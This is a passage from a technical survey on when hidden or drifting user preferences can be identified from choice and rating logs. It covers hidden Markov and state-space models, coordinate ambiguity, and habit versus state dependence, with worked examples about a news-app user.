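| States | Options | Gassiat and colleagues | Allman and colleagues, generic | Alexandrovich and colleagues, settled | Alexandrovich and colleagues, any start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | Does not apply | 5 | 7 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 36 |
| 5 | 3 | Does not apply | 5 | 11 | 188 |

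Sequences of these lengths are sufficient, and shorter ones may also work. The analyst must know the probabilities of these sequences, and estimating them takes data from many users or a log much longer than the sequences themselves.

If two states have identical choice distributions, even an infinite log may not be enough to tell the states apart. Suppose Ana sometimes reads sport because she loves it and sometimes because her colleagues talk about it. If she makes the same choices in both states and is equally likely to go back to news from either, we can't tell from her clicks when she moves between them. Alexandrovich and colleagues show that such a model reduces exactly to one with fewer states.

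### Menus and the number of states

Whether two states look the same depends on the menu. Two states may favour sport over news in the same proportion but differ completely about politics and economics, and choices in an app that offers only sport and news would never reveal that difference.

A fixed menu also limits how many states can be recovered from three choices. With $J$ options, at most $J$ choice distributions can be linearly independent, so the theorem of Gassiat and colleagues applies only when there are no more states than options. For a thumbs-up button that records only yes or no, the limit is two states. Longer sequences relax this limit, as the table shows.

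Varying the menu also helps. Suppose the app tosses a coin each week to offer Ana either sport and news or sport and weather, and records which menu it offered. Each state now has two probabilities of choosing sport, one for each menu, and three states can have linearly independent distributions of menus and choices. Observing several choices per period has a similar effect if the state stays fixed during the period. With five yes-or-no choices a week, the number of yes answers can take six values, so up to six states can have linearly independent distributions.

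The analyst must also know or estimate the number of states. Alexandrovich and colleagues prove that the full distribution of the choices determines this number among models that meet their conditions. With only three binary choices, though, a three-state model has so many unknowns that it can often match a two-state model exactly. Analysts usually fit models with different numbers of states and compare them using criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters.

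### Permanent differences that look like changing preferences

A single transition rule is misleading when people differ permanently, as with the news fans, half of whom never changed their preference. Netzer, Ebbes and Bijmolt (2016), in *Hidden Markov Models in Marketing*, warn that if a hidden Markov model ignores such differences, its states will reflect them as well as changes over time.

This can happen without any loss of fit. Suppose that users have the two states from Ana's example and that half of them never change state, with equal numbers in A and B. The other half move between A and B, staying put with probability 0.6 each week. A two-state model with a single transition rule reproduces the probability of every run of three clicks exactly, but its parameters are wrong. Its states have sport probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.35, and everyone stays put with probability 0.93 each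 week. The model therefore implies that each user changes preference about once every 15 weeks, when in fact half never do and the others change every two and a half weeks on average.

Longer logs expose the error, because permanent differences create a correlation between clicks that never fades:

| Autocovariance at lag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual population | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
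| Two-state model | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.015 |

Netzer, Ebbes and Bijmolt recommend letting the starting probabilities and the transition matrix vary between customers, and the choice distributions where needed. If the choice distributions vary, however, a state no longer means the same thing for every customer. A "high" state might mean ten purchases a month for one customer and two for another.

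### When transitions depend on what the person was shown

An input-dependent hidden Markov model can represent a recommender's influence on preferences. It replaces the single transition matrix $Q$ with a matrix $Q(z)$ for each input $z$, such as a type of front page, so the analyst must recover several transition rules.

An experiment makes this fairly easy. Suppose the app shows a random half of its users a sport-heavy page between weeks 2 and 3, and everyone else the usual page. The two halves have the same choice distributions and the same mix of states in week 2, so they differ only in the transition that follows. The three-click table for each half gives the transition matrix for the page those users saw.

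Without random assignment, users who get the sport-heavy page are likely to be in different states from those who don't, because the app selects them by their past clicks. The analyst can still allow for this if the log contains everything the app used to select them. The inputs must also vary separately. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026), which applies the theorems of Alexandrovich and colleagues to a model of linked binary variables, adds the condition that no observed covariate is an exact linear combination of the others. For example, if the app shows the sport-heavy page every weekend and at no other time, no amount of data will separate the effect of the page from that of the weekend.

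An input can also enter the choice model, where it changes what people choose now without changing their state. Netzer, Ebbes and Bijmolt leave it to the researcher to decide where each input goes, and suggest the transition matrix for those that should have long-term effects. The two options lead to different predictions about what happens after the input ends. If the sport-heavy page raises the chance of moving from B to A from 0.1 to 0.5 for one week, a user who was in state B is 24 percentage points more likely to open sport in the following week, 19 points in the week after and 10 points in the fifth week. If the page affected only the choice model, its effect would stop as soon as the usual page came back.

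This test assumes that an effect can outlast the page only through the preference state, but habit could also make it last. A person with no hidden state, whose chance of opening sport depended in the right way on all her past clicks, would match the two-state example exactly. The econometricians Yingyao Hu and Matthew Shum have extended the identification argument to models in which choices also affect the next state, though that requires its own assumptions.

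### What makes a hidden state a preference?

Even when the theorems apply, they recover only some unseen variable that persists over time and affects choices. Researchers need a further argument to call it a preference.

In an example from Netzer, Ebbes and Bijmolt, a customer who prefers brand B to brand A still buys A 10% of the time, perhaps because a guest likes it, and has an 80% chance of still preferring B in the next period. They argue that underlying preferences are more stable than purchases, so a persistent hidden state is a better guide to preference than any one purchase. This is a good reason to ignore the guest, but not causes that last longer. If the customer's local shop stopped stocking brand A for a few months, the hidden state would be just as persistent, even if their preference had not changed.

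*A Hidden Markov Model of Customer Relationship Dynamics* (Netzer, Lattin and Srinivasan, 2008) uses ordinary transaction data to fit a model in which customers move among "relationship states" that affect how they buy. The chance of moving depends on encounters between the customer and the firm, so one encounter can have a lasting effect by moving the customer to another state. A firm can use such a model to learn which encounters lead to more buying without deciding what the states are. A customer in a high-buying state might like the firm more, need its products more or have more money. "Relationship" is a more cautious name than "preference" because it covers all three possibilities. Calling the states preferences would require evidence against the last two.

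El Zarwi and colleagues make a stronger claim about travel in Santiago, Chile. In February 2007 the city introduced Transantiago, a complete redesign of its public transport. They used four one-week surveys of how university employees travelled to work, the first about two months before the change and the last in October 2008. They analysed 220 people who took part in all four. Buses accounted for 40.6% of trips in the first survey and 21.6% in the last.

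Their model has four states, which differ in the modes of travel that people consider and in their sensitivity to time, cost and transfers. The estimated shares were:

| State | First survey | Last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 36% | 40% |
| Bus users | 39% | 20% |
| Bus and metro users | 14% | 24% |
| Car and metro users | 11% | 16% |

People changed state much more than these totals show, with nearly 40% doing so between one survey and the next. The chance of moving to a state depends on income, sex, car ownership and how well the transport system serves someone with that state's preferences. A free bus pass, for example, makes the states that include buses more attractive.

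El Zarwi and colleagues have more reason to call their hidden states preferences than persistence alone would give them. Their choice model includes travel time, walking time, waiting time, cost and transfers, so a slower bus can reduce bus use without any change of state. Each state also has its own trade-off between time and money, which is much closer to what economists mean by a preference than just a probability of taking the bus.

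But the estimates are too weak to support much of this interpretation. The effect of cost, on which the estimated value of time depends, was not statistically significant in any of the four states. People in the bus state always take the bus, so their choices there contain no information about how they trade time against money. The model has to infer this from when they enter and leave the state. Only three of the 13 coefficients tested for how service quality affects transitions were significant.

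Another problem is treating the set of modes that people consider as part of their preferences. Someone who takes only the bus may dislike driving or may have no car. El Zarwi and colleagues include car ownership in the transition rule, but not as a limit on what people can choose. The redesign also made buses less reliable and the metro extremely crowded, but the choice model includes neither reliability nor crowding. If commuters stopped taking buses because the service had become unreliable, the model could record this as a change of preference.

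El Zarwi and colleagues chose a model with four states, partly because it made more sense to them than the one with three. Two of their measures of fit favoured four states and another favoured three. They treat people's tendency to stay in the same state as habit, and assume that the states account for all habit. But people with stable tastes and no habits would also stay in the same state.

To check their method, they simulated 5,000 people over ten periods from a two-state model and recovered the transition and choice probabilities to within 0.02. This shows the method works when its assumptions hold and data are plentiful, but the Santiago data covered far fewer people and periods. For a 10% rise in income, their model predicted that 49% of trips would use only public transport, while two models without transitions predicted 45% and 54%. Modeling changes in people's states can therefore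 matter for policy, but they did not compare any of these forecasts with what people later did.

Some recommender research has inferred preferences from hidden states with less support. Eskandanian and Mobasher (2018), in *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models*, fitted hidden Markov models to music playlists, found the most likely sequence of states for each playlist, and treated the most prominent change of state as a change in the user's preferences. To test this on data with known change points, they joined pieces of two randomly chosen Spotify playlists and treated the join as the point where the preference changed. This tests how well the method detects a change in the kind of music, which a person with stable tastes could also produce by switching from a running playlist to a dinner playlist.

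## When can a gradually drifting preference be recovered?

In a hidden Markov model, Ana's preference jumps between a few fixed states, but many tastes change gradually. A state-space model can represent gradual change by treating the preference state $\theta_t$ as one or more numbers that move a little at each step. If people give ratings and the recommendations vary enough, an analyst can learn how quickly a shift in taste fades and how recommendations affect later ratings. The size of the shift is harder to determine because it depends on units that can't be learned from the ratings.

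### Learning from the effects of past recommendations

When the app shows Ana a story, her reaction reveals something about her taste, but the story may also change that taste. Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, analysed a simple model with both effects:

$$\theta_{t+1} = A\theta_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = u_t^\top C\,\theta_t + z_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is a list of $p$ numbers describing the recommended item, and the response $y_t$ is now a rating instead of a choice. $A$ sets how much of the present preference carries over, $B$ sets how the item shifts that preference, and $C$ sets how the preference and the item combine to produce a rating. The terms $w_t$ and $z_t$ are random noise. The first equation is the transition rule, and the second replaces the choice model.

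In the simplest case, all of these are single numbers. Let $\theta_t$ be Ana's taste for sport over politics, and let $u_t$ be 1 for a sport story and −1 for a politics story. She rates one story a week, and we record each rating as its difference from her usual score. When $\theta_t$ is positive, she tends to rate sport above zero and politics below it.

The analyst can't see $\theta_t$, but can replace it with the things that produced it. Applying the first equation $L$ times and substituting the result into the second gives

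$$y_t = \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} u_t^\top C A^i B\, u_{t-1-i} \;+\; u_t^\top C A^L \theta_{t-L} \;+\; \text{noise}.$$

The sum contains only recommendations, which the analyst observes, and the unknown matrices $CB$, $CAB$, $CA^2B$ and so on. An ordinary regression of the ratings on products of present and past recommendations therefore estimates these matrices. The term with the old preference $\theta_{t-L}$ becomes negligible for large $L$ if the system is stable, meaning the effect of any past preference eventually fades.

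Suppose the app tosses a coin each week to choose between sport and politics. On average, Ana rates a story 2 points above her usual score if it is on the same subject as last week's, and 2 points below if it is not. The same comparison with the story from two weeks ago gives 1.6 points above and 1.6 below. So $CB = 2$ and $CAB = 1.6$, which gives $A = CAB/CB = 0.8$.

These products are enough to predict her average rating under any sequence of recommendations, including those from a recommender nobody has deployed. But the predictions depend heavily on the model being linear. If the app showed Ana only sport, her predicted rating would climb towards $2/(1-0.8) = 10$. An app that picks each story by tossing a coin shows ten sport stories in a row only once in 1,024 tries, so the data contain little evidence about whether the effects of a long run add up in this way.

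### The size of a shift depends on the units

An algorithm that Ho and Kalman published in 1966 goes back from these products to $A$, $B$ and $C$. It arranges them in a grid and splits the grid into a column and a row:

$$\begin{pmatrix} CB & CAB \\ CAB & CA^2B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} B & AB \end{pmatrix}.$$

For Ana, the grid contains 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.28. One way to split it is into the column (2, 1.6) and the row (1, 0.8). The first entries give $C = 2$ and $B = 1$, and the ratio within the column gives $A = 0.8$. The method is the same for a preference with several dimensions, but the grid is larger and its entries are matrices. It works if recommendations can push the preference in every direction, perhaps over several steps, and if every direction of preference eventually affects the ratings.

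The same grid also splits into the column (1, 0.8) and the row (2, 1.6), which gives $C = 1$ and $B = 2$. Without noise, the two models give:

| Week | Story | Preference if $B=1$, $C=2$ | Preference if $B=2$, $C=1$ | Rating in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sport | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Sport | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Politics | 1.8 | 3.6 | −3.6 |
| 4 | Sport | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

This ambiguity is general. Take any invertible matrix $S$ and define $\tilde\theta_t = S\theta_t$, $\tilde A = SAS^{-1}$, $\tilde B = SB$, $\tilde C = CS^{-1}$ and $\tilde w_t = Sw_t$. Then

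$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = S(A\theta_t + Bu_t + w_t) = \tilde A\tilde\theta_t + \tilde B u_t + \tilde w_t,$$

$$u_t^\top\tilde C\tilde\theta_t = u_t^\top CS^{-1}S\theta_t = u_t^\top C\theta_t.$$

The new model has the same form as the old one and gives the same ratings for every sequence of recommendations, so the two are observationally equivalent. The table uses $S = 2$.

The first sport story therefore shifts Ana's preference by 1 in one model and by 2 in the other, and neither figure is more correct. With several dimensions, even comparisons between shifts depend on the units. Suppose her taste for sport rises by 3 and her taste for politics by 2. If we measure her taste for politics in units half as large, it rises by 4 and becomes the bigger change. A rule that limits how far a recommender may shift its users' preferences is therefore meaningless until someone chooses the units. A limit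 on how far it may shift their ratings avoids this problem, because all the equivalent models predict the same ratings. A shift in preference also fades at the same rate in all of them. With $A = 0.8$, a shift in Ana's taste loses half its size in about three weeks.

### Known item features fix the units

Suppose the analyst describes each story by measured features, such as how much of it is about sport, and assumes that the rating is $u_t^\top\theta_t$ plus noise. This sets $C$ equal to the identity matrix. Any change of coordinates would alter $C$, so the ambiguity disappears. Each entry of $\theta_t$ is now the number of rating points that one more unit of the matching feature adds. In Ana's case, this assumption leaves only the model with $C = 1$ and $B = 2$.

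Known features also help when recommendations don't affect preferences at all. Then $B = 0$, so every product $CA^iB$ is zero and regressing ratings on past recommendations gives no information about $A$. *Time varying regression with hidden linear dynamics* (Jadbabaie, Mania and colleagues, 2021) shows how to recover $A$ from the squares and products of the ratings instead. Suppose Ana's taste for sport fluctuates around zero, and some stories have no sport ($u = 0$) while others are all sport ($u = 1$). Her squared ratings average 1 for stories with no sport and 5 for stories that are all sport, so the noise has variance 1 and her taste has variance 4. When two stories in a row are all sport, the product of her two ratings averages 3.2. This average equals $A$ times the variance of her taste, so $A = 3.2/4 = 0.8$.

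Many recommenders learn both item features and each user's preferences from ratings. The standard method, matrix factorisation, represents every user and every item by a list of numbers and multiplies the lists to predict ratings. Multiplying all the user lists by a matrix and undoing this in the item lists leaves the predictions unchanged, so the ambiguity returns. If a platform refits such a model every month, Ana's list can change a lot even if none of her predicted ratings do. To measure drift, the platform has to keep the item lists fixed or align them between months.

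The transition rule must also stay the same over time. Jadbabaie and colleagues note that if $A$, $B$ and $C$ were unknown and different at every step, they could not be identified from a single log, because each new set of unknowns would come with only one data point.

### Which recommendations are varied enough?

If the app never shows Ana anything about opera, we can't learn directly from her ratings whether she likes it. More precisely, adding a vector $v$ to her preference changes no rating if $u^\top CA^iv = 0$ for every item $u$ on offer and every $i$. The condition includes $A^i$ because a taste for opera might later affect her taste for something the app does show. If it never does, her taste for opera could change completely without affecting her ratings. Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. If every sport story is a video and every video is a sport story,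 we can learn only the combined appeal of sport and video from the ratings.

The regression also needs variation in the order of the stories, because it uses products of present and past recommendations. If the app strictly alternates between sport and politics, every story differs from last week's and matches the one from two weeks ago. After the early weeks, Ana's average rating settles at $-CB/(1+A)$, or −1.11. The average would be the same if each story's effect lasted only one week ($A = 0$) and $CB$ were 1.11, so the regression can't distinguish the two cases.

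The preference itself must vary too. Jadbabaie and colleagues point out that no method can fully recover $A$ if the hidden states never leave a smaller subspace. For example, if Ana's interest in politics always falls by exactly as much as her interest in sport rises, no one can tell from her log what would happen after both had risen.

Sattar and colleagues prove that random recommendations provide enough variation with high probability if the log is long enough. They assume the app draws each item independently of the others, with equal variation in all directions. Real recommenders choose items based on past ratings, which can bias the regression. If Ana's taste drifts towards sport by chance, the app may respond by showing her more sport. Her high sport ratings then follow a run of sport stories, so in the regression the stories wrongly appear to have raised her taste.

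Recommenders also tend to reduce variation as they learn. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses an algorithm that assumes preferences are fixed, while its users' preferences move towards whatever it recommends. The paper finds that algorithms that explore less and mostly show what already seems to work can polarise users' preferences. Exploration supplies the variation an analyst needs, but it also affects users. If showing Ana a random selection of stories changes her taste, the experiment changes the preference it is measuring.

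### How many ratings does it take?

With random recommendations, the error in the estimated products shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of ratings, so halving the error takes about four times as many ratings. The number of unknowns can be a bigger obstacle. The regression has $p^2L$ unknowns, where $p$ is the number of item features and $L$ is the number of past recommendations included, so 20 features and 10 past recommendations give 4,000. Someone who rated one story a day would need 11 years to supply as many ratings as there are unknowns. In practice, the analyst has to either use few features or pool ratings from many people and assume that they share $A$, $B$ and $C$.

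The regression can't include too few past recommendations either. With $A = 0.8$, a story's effect on Ana's ratings takes about ten weeks to fall to a tenth of its initial size. The closer $A$ is to 1, the longer the effects last and the more past recommendations the regression must include.

The 2024 guarantee holds even when the noise often takes extreme values, but cutting the chance of exceeding the stated error from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many ratings. Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, proved a sharper result for noise whose extreme values are very rare, under which the same improvement takes only slightly more data. In their model, the hidden state can also affect the rating regardless of the item, as when someone in a good mood rates everything highly. The model in *Probabilistic Formulations for System Identification of Linear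 Dynamics with Bilinear Observation Models* (2025) adds a direct effect of the item, which could represent a story so well written that people rate it highly whatever their tastes.

### What choices leave out

Ana's choices between stories depend only on the differences in how much she values them, so they can't show that she has come to like all of them more. Ratings can show this, and so can choices if the menu includes closing the app, because she will close it less often.

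As in the logit model, choices don't determine the scale of a preference. *Spectral learning of Bernoulli linear dynamical systems models* (Stone, Sagiv and colleagues, 2023) studies linear drift behind yes-or-no choices, where a person chooses "yes" when a hidden number is above zero. With ratings, the variance can be calculated from the average rating and the average squared rating. But a choice coded as 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average square adds no information, and the paper sets the hidden number's variance to 1.

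The correlation over time survives, but the analyst has to calculate it correctly. Suppose Ana opens sport half the time, and opens it in both of two consecutive weeks 40% of the time. If the hidden numbers are normally distributed, their correlation $r$ satisfies

$$0.4 = \tfrac14 + \frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi},$$

so $r = 0.81$. An analyst who treated the clicks as if they were ratings would calculate a correlation of only 0.6 and conclude that her taste was less persistent than it is.

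Stone and colleagues use this kind of conversion and then apply a standard method for linear systems. In one simulation with 256,000 time points, their average error in the long-run effects of the inputs was 0.19, compared with 2.25 when they treated the choices as ratings. When there were fewer choices per period than hidden dimensions, the advantage nearly vanished, with errors of 3.71 and 3.90. This is worrying for preference research because a person who makes one choice at a time may well have several tastes that drift separately.

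Choices are also uninformative when a person values one option much more than the other. If the gap in value between sport and news grows from 4 to 6, the share of the time a logit chooser picks sport rises only from 98% to 99.8%. A rating could show that change within a few weeks, but a log of choices would show only about one fewer news story in every 65 choices.

### Random walks and smoothness

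Analysts who don't want to estimate $A$ and $B$ often assume that tastes follow a random walk, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + w_t$, which sets $A = 1$ and $B = 0$. Taste is then equally likely to move either way at each step, and the moves don't depend on what the app shows or on how far taste has already moved.

Suppose Ana rates one sport story each week, and her rating is $y_t = \theta_t + z_t$, where $\theta_t$ is her taste and $z_t$ is noise. Let $q$ be the variance of the weekly change in her taste and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The week-to-week changes in her ratings have variance $q + 2\sigma^2$, and the covariance between one change and the next is $-\sigma^2$, so the analyst can calculate $q$ by adding twice the covariance to the variance. The typical speed of drift is therefore identifiable, but it can be very hard to estimate. If $q = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the calculation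 is $2.01 - 2 = 0.01$, and a sampling error of 1% in either number would be larger than $q$ itself.

Her trajectory remains uncertain even if the analyst knows $q$ and $\sigma^2$. With these values, the best running estimate of her taste gives about 10% of the weight to the newest rating and less and less to older ones. If her taste suddenly changed, the estimate would take seven weeks to move halfway to the new level. An estimate made afterward from the whole log would be a smooth curve that began to rise before the change. Such a curve is not evidence that her taste changed gradually, because large jumps are extremely unlikely under the model.

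Jadbabaie and colleagues object that assuming slow change ignores useful structure, such as seasonal patterns. If Ana's interest in football returns every August, a random walk would still model each return as an unrelated chance event.

The theorems about unknown $A$ require the effects of past preferences to fade, so they don't cover random walks. The error bound of Jadbabaie and colleagues grows without limit as $A$ approaches 1. Researchers have proved guarantees for random walks when the link between state and response is linear and fixed, but Sattar and colleagues describe the extension to bilinear responses as an open question in their 2026 tutorial.

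Another approach assumes that preferences change smoothly but specifies no transition rule. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (Lu, Shi and Tian, 2025) gives each item a score that varies continuously over time, and the chance that one item beats another depends on the ratio of their scores. It estimates the scores at a given date by giving more weight to comparisons made near that date. Since only ratios matter, it scales the scores to add up to one, which can make a single score misleading when read in isolation. Suppose sport, news and weather have scores of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and sport then becomes twice as attractive while the others stay the same. The score of sport rises to 0.67, and the score of news falls to 0.17. The choices would be the same if sport had stayed as it was and the other two had become half as attractive.

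### Neural models make the ambiguity worse

In a linear model, the analyst can stretch or mix the coordinates of a preference without changing any rating. In a neural model with no restrictions, the analyst can also replace $\theta_t$ with any smooth invertible function of it and undo the change elsewhere in the model. Suppose Ana's preference moves from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. If we relabel each value $\theta$ as $2^\theta$, the path becomes 1, 2, 4 and 8. Both paths fit the same choices, even though the first is steady and the second accelerates.

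The freedom to mix coordinates also makes unclear the split that Wang and colleagues studied, between stable preferences and responses to an unseen environment. Suppose Ana's stable taste gap between sport and news is −1, and her response to the environment adds 0 at her desk and 3 on the train. The app adds the two parts to get −1 at the desk and 2 on the train. In an equivalent model, the "stable" part is −1 at the desk and 2 on the train, and the app scores the stories using only that part.

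Wang and colleagues make the preference recoverable again by adding two restrictions. First, the unseen environment must follow a particular type of distribution, such as a normal distribution, whose parameters depend on context that the app observes. This limits how an analyst can transform the environment. Second, each circumstantial preference must be a polynomial function of those before it in a known order, plus its own environmental influence. The polynomials' coefficients also depend on the observed context, and this limits the mixing. Either restriction alone would leave one of the two ambiguities.

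The observed context must also vary enough. With three environmental factors whose means and variances both depend on context, the theorem requires at least seven contexts that change these parameters in independent ways. Different preferences must also lead to different item scores.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the choices reveal how item scores are distributed among users in the same context. They acknowledge that this assumption is stronger than the choice probabilities alone support. For example, if each user clicks only once, a group with mixed tastes can look the same as one whose members all have the same tastes.

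If all of this holds, the data determine the circumstantial preferences except for their order and a separate invertible relabelling of each one. The analyst can then identify which parts respond to unseen circumstances, but not the size of the response, because $\theta$ could still be relabelled as $2^\theta$.

Even this doesn't solve the problem of changing preferences. The model has no transition rule. The unseen environment doesn't directly affect its "stable" part, but that part can still depend on the observed context. To apply the model to new data, Wang and colleagues assume that the mix of observed contexts has changed but how preferences respond to circumstances has not. A lasting change in how Ana responds to the train would violate that assumption.

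### Hidden regimes in place of observed context

*Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä and Hyvärinen, 2020) uses a hidden Markov state where Wang and colleagues use observed context. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent hidden signals from observed mixtures of them, such as separate voices from recordings of a crowded room. If the mixing can be nonlinear and the data have no structure over time, infinitely many sets of signals fit. Hälvä and Hyvärinen assume that the signals' distributions depend on a hidden state that follows a Markov chain, and they prove that the resulting model is identifiable.

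They use the theorem of Gassiat and colleagues to recover the distribution of observations in each state. The differences between those distributions then restrict the possible mixing functions.

This result suits sensor readings better than choices. It requires an invertible mixing function, so each observation must determine all the hidden signals at that moment. A click can't do this, because it takes one of a few values while a preference state can take infinitely many. A record of how long Ana spends on each of many subjects would come closer. The model also doesn't include gradual drift, because the signals depend on the past only through the hidden state.

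A switching dynamical system allows both gradual drift and sudden change. It has several regimes $r$, each with its own transition rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = A_{r_t}\theta_t + B_{r_t}u_t + w_t.$$

For example, Ana's taste might drift slowly for most of the year and quickly during an election campaign. Stone and colleagues mention that neuroscientists use such switching systems to model brain activity and behaviour. The theorem of Gassiat and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because it requires observations to be independent once we know the regimes. In these systems, Ana's rating this week also depends on where her taste was last week.

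The coordinate ambiguity, however, carries over from the model with one regime. Applying the same matrix $S$ in every regime changes all the preference states without changing any ratings. Known item features remove this ambiguity, as they do there, but the regimes must still differ in a way that affects the ratings. If Ana's taste drifts in the same way during a campaign as at any other time, we can't tell from her ratings when the campaign began.

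## Did past choices change the preference or only reveal it?

If Ana opened sport last week, she is more likely to open it this week. One explanation is that last week's click revealed a taste she still has. Another is choice dependence, in which reading about sport strengthened the taste. If the app filled her front page with sport for a month, she would end up liking sport more if reading strengthens the taste, but her taste would stay the same if her clicks only reveal it.

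Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, set out the standard distinction between true and spurious state dependence. True state dependence means that an experience changes later preferences, prices or constraints, so an otherwise identical person without the experience would behave differently. Spurious state dependence means that people differ in some lasting way the analyst can't see, and their past behaviour is only evidence of that difference. "State" here refers to the past experience, not to a hidden preference state.

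The distinction matters for policy. Heckman contrasts two views of unemployment. If being out of work makes people less employable, a short-term jobs programme has lasting benefits. If instead some people are more prone to unemployment, the benefits end when the programme does.

Heckman illustrated the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws a ball from their own urn every period and puts it back. For Ana, a red ball means opening sport.

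| What happens to the urns | Do past draws help predict the next one? | Do they affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same urn, and it never changes | No | No |
| People have different urns, which never change | Yes | No |
| Each red draw adds red balls to that person's urn | Yes | Yes |
| After each draw, chance replaces some of the balls, whatever colour came up | Yes | No |

The last row describes a taste that drifts by itself, as in the hidden Markov and state-space models without feedback. Draws become less informative with time because many of the balls have since been replaced at random.

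Even when past choices truly affect later ones (true state dependence), preferences need not have changed. Heckman found that past employment made married women beyond their childbearing years more likely to work, even after allowing for very general unobserved differences between them. This may be partly because work builds skills and so raises wages. Estimates that handled the unobserved differences badly greatly overstated the effect of past work. The differences also faded over time, so it was also a mistake to treat each woman as having a permanent inclination to work plus random noise.

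### A habit can imitate a hidden preference

A person with no hidden preference state at all can reproduce the probabilities of every short run of choices. Suppose we know the probability $p(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ of each run of $n$ consecutive choices, and that these probabilities are the same whenever the run begins. Define a habit that depends only on the last $n-1$ choices:

$$h(y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}) = \frac{p(y_1,\dots,y_n)}{p(y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})}.$$

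We draw the first $n-1$ choices from their known distribution and the next one from the habit $h$. Multiplying the two probabilities gives $p(y_1,\dots,y_n)$, so the first $n$ choices have the right distribution. Because the probabilities don't depend on when a run begins, the last $n-1$ of these choices have the same distribution as the first $n-1$. Applying $h$ again therefore gives the right distribution for the next run of $n$, and so on for every later run. If some run of $n-1$ choices never occurs, we can define $h$ after it in any way.

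For the two-state example, in which Ana moves between a state where she opens sport 90% of the time and one where she opens it 30% of the time, the habit is:

| Last two clicks, older first | Chance of sport next |
|---|---|
| Sport, sport | 0.78 |
| News, sport | 0.57 |
| Sport, news | 0.48 |
| News, news | 0.38 |

Someone with this habit produces every run of three clicks exactly as often as Ana does. Three clicks were enough to recover the two-state model earlier only because none of the models considered included a habit. An analyst who fitted the habit model instead would conclude that Ana's clicks strongly affect her taste. Her estimated taste gap, in logits, would be 1.3 after two sports clicks and −0.5 after two news clicks.

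Runs of four clicks distinguish the two models. If Ana has hidden states, she opens sport 53% of the time after sport, sport, news, but only 41% of the time after news, sport, news. The habit model predicts 48% in both cases because it uses only the last two clicks. But a habit model that uses the last three clicks fits every run of four, and one that uses the last four fits every run of five. Each increase in run length rules out the previous habit model, but a model that uses one more click fits the longer runs, so the analyst can rule out habit only by assuming a limit on how many past clicks affect the next one.

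Hidden preferences can also produce the same clicks as a habit. In a rival to the table's two-click habit, Ana has four hidden preference states, one named after each pair of clicks. In the "news, sport" state she always wants sport, then moves to "sport, sport" with probability 0.57 or to "sport, news" with probability 0.43. The other states work the same way. Her preferences change by themselves and her clicks only express them, but every log, however long, has the same probability as under the habit.

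An experiment that changes the menu can separate these models. Suppose the app removes all sports stories for a random half of its users for one week, then restores the usual menu the week after. If preferences change by themselves, 60% of users in each half will open sport after it returns. If the two-click habit model is right, and a click forms a habit even when there was nothing else to choose, only 44% of the users who lost sport will open it.

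### Records that start in the middle

Without an experiment, an analyst has to allow for lasting differences between people, which is difficult because the first recorded choice already depends on those differences. Suppose half of the users are sports fans who open sport in 80% of weeks, the other half open it in 20% of weeks, and nobody forms habits. Of the users who opened sport in the first recorded week, 80% are fans, so 68% of that group open it again in the second week, compared with 32% of the users who didn't open it in the first.

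Now suppose an analyst allows for fans and non-fans but assumes that both groups were equally likely to open sport in the first recorded week. The first click then gives no information about who is a fan, so the analyst can attribute the gap of 36 percentage points only to habit. The initial-conditions problem is that the first recorded choice already reflects a person's taste, and perhaps also habits formed before the record began, and the analyst has to assume something about how they are related.

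Longer logs help because later clicks gradually reveal who the fans are. But in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) found from simulations and shopping records that simple, popular ways of handling the first choice are likely to cause bias even in relatively long panels. The estimated effect of past purchases can be wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5. They correct for this by estimating the starting states together with the model's other unknowns.

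Another approach avoids the starting distribution altogether. Suppose each person has a fixed taste $\eta$, and having just opened sport adds $\beta$ to its appeal:

$$P(\text{sport}_t) = \frac{e^{\eta + \beta y_{t-1}}}{1 + e^{\eta + \beta y_{t-1}}},$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is 1 if the last click was sport and 0 if it was news. Estimating a separate $\eta$ for every person doesn't solve the problem. As Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, explain, most nonlinear models of this kind give the wrong answer when each person's record is short, however many people there are. Econometricians call this the incidental-parameters problem.

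The solution is to compare sequences in which $\eta$ cancels. Take news, news, sport, sport (NNSS) and news, sport, news, sport (NSNS). Both start with news and contain two sports clicks. In both, two of the last three clicks follow news and one follows sport, so the denominators are the same. The only difference is that NNSS contains a sports click straight after another, which contributes an extra factor of $e^{\beta}$. So, for every person,

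$$\frac{P(\text{NNSS})}{P(\text{NSNS})} = e^{\beta}.$$

If 3,000 users show the first pattern and 1,500 show the second, then $e^\beta$ is about 2 and $\beta$ is about 0.7. This works for any mixture of fans and non-fans and any relationship between their tastes and first recorded clicks.

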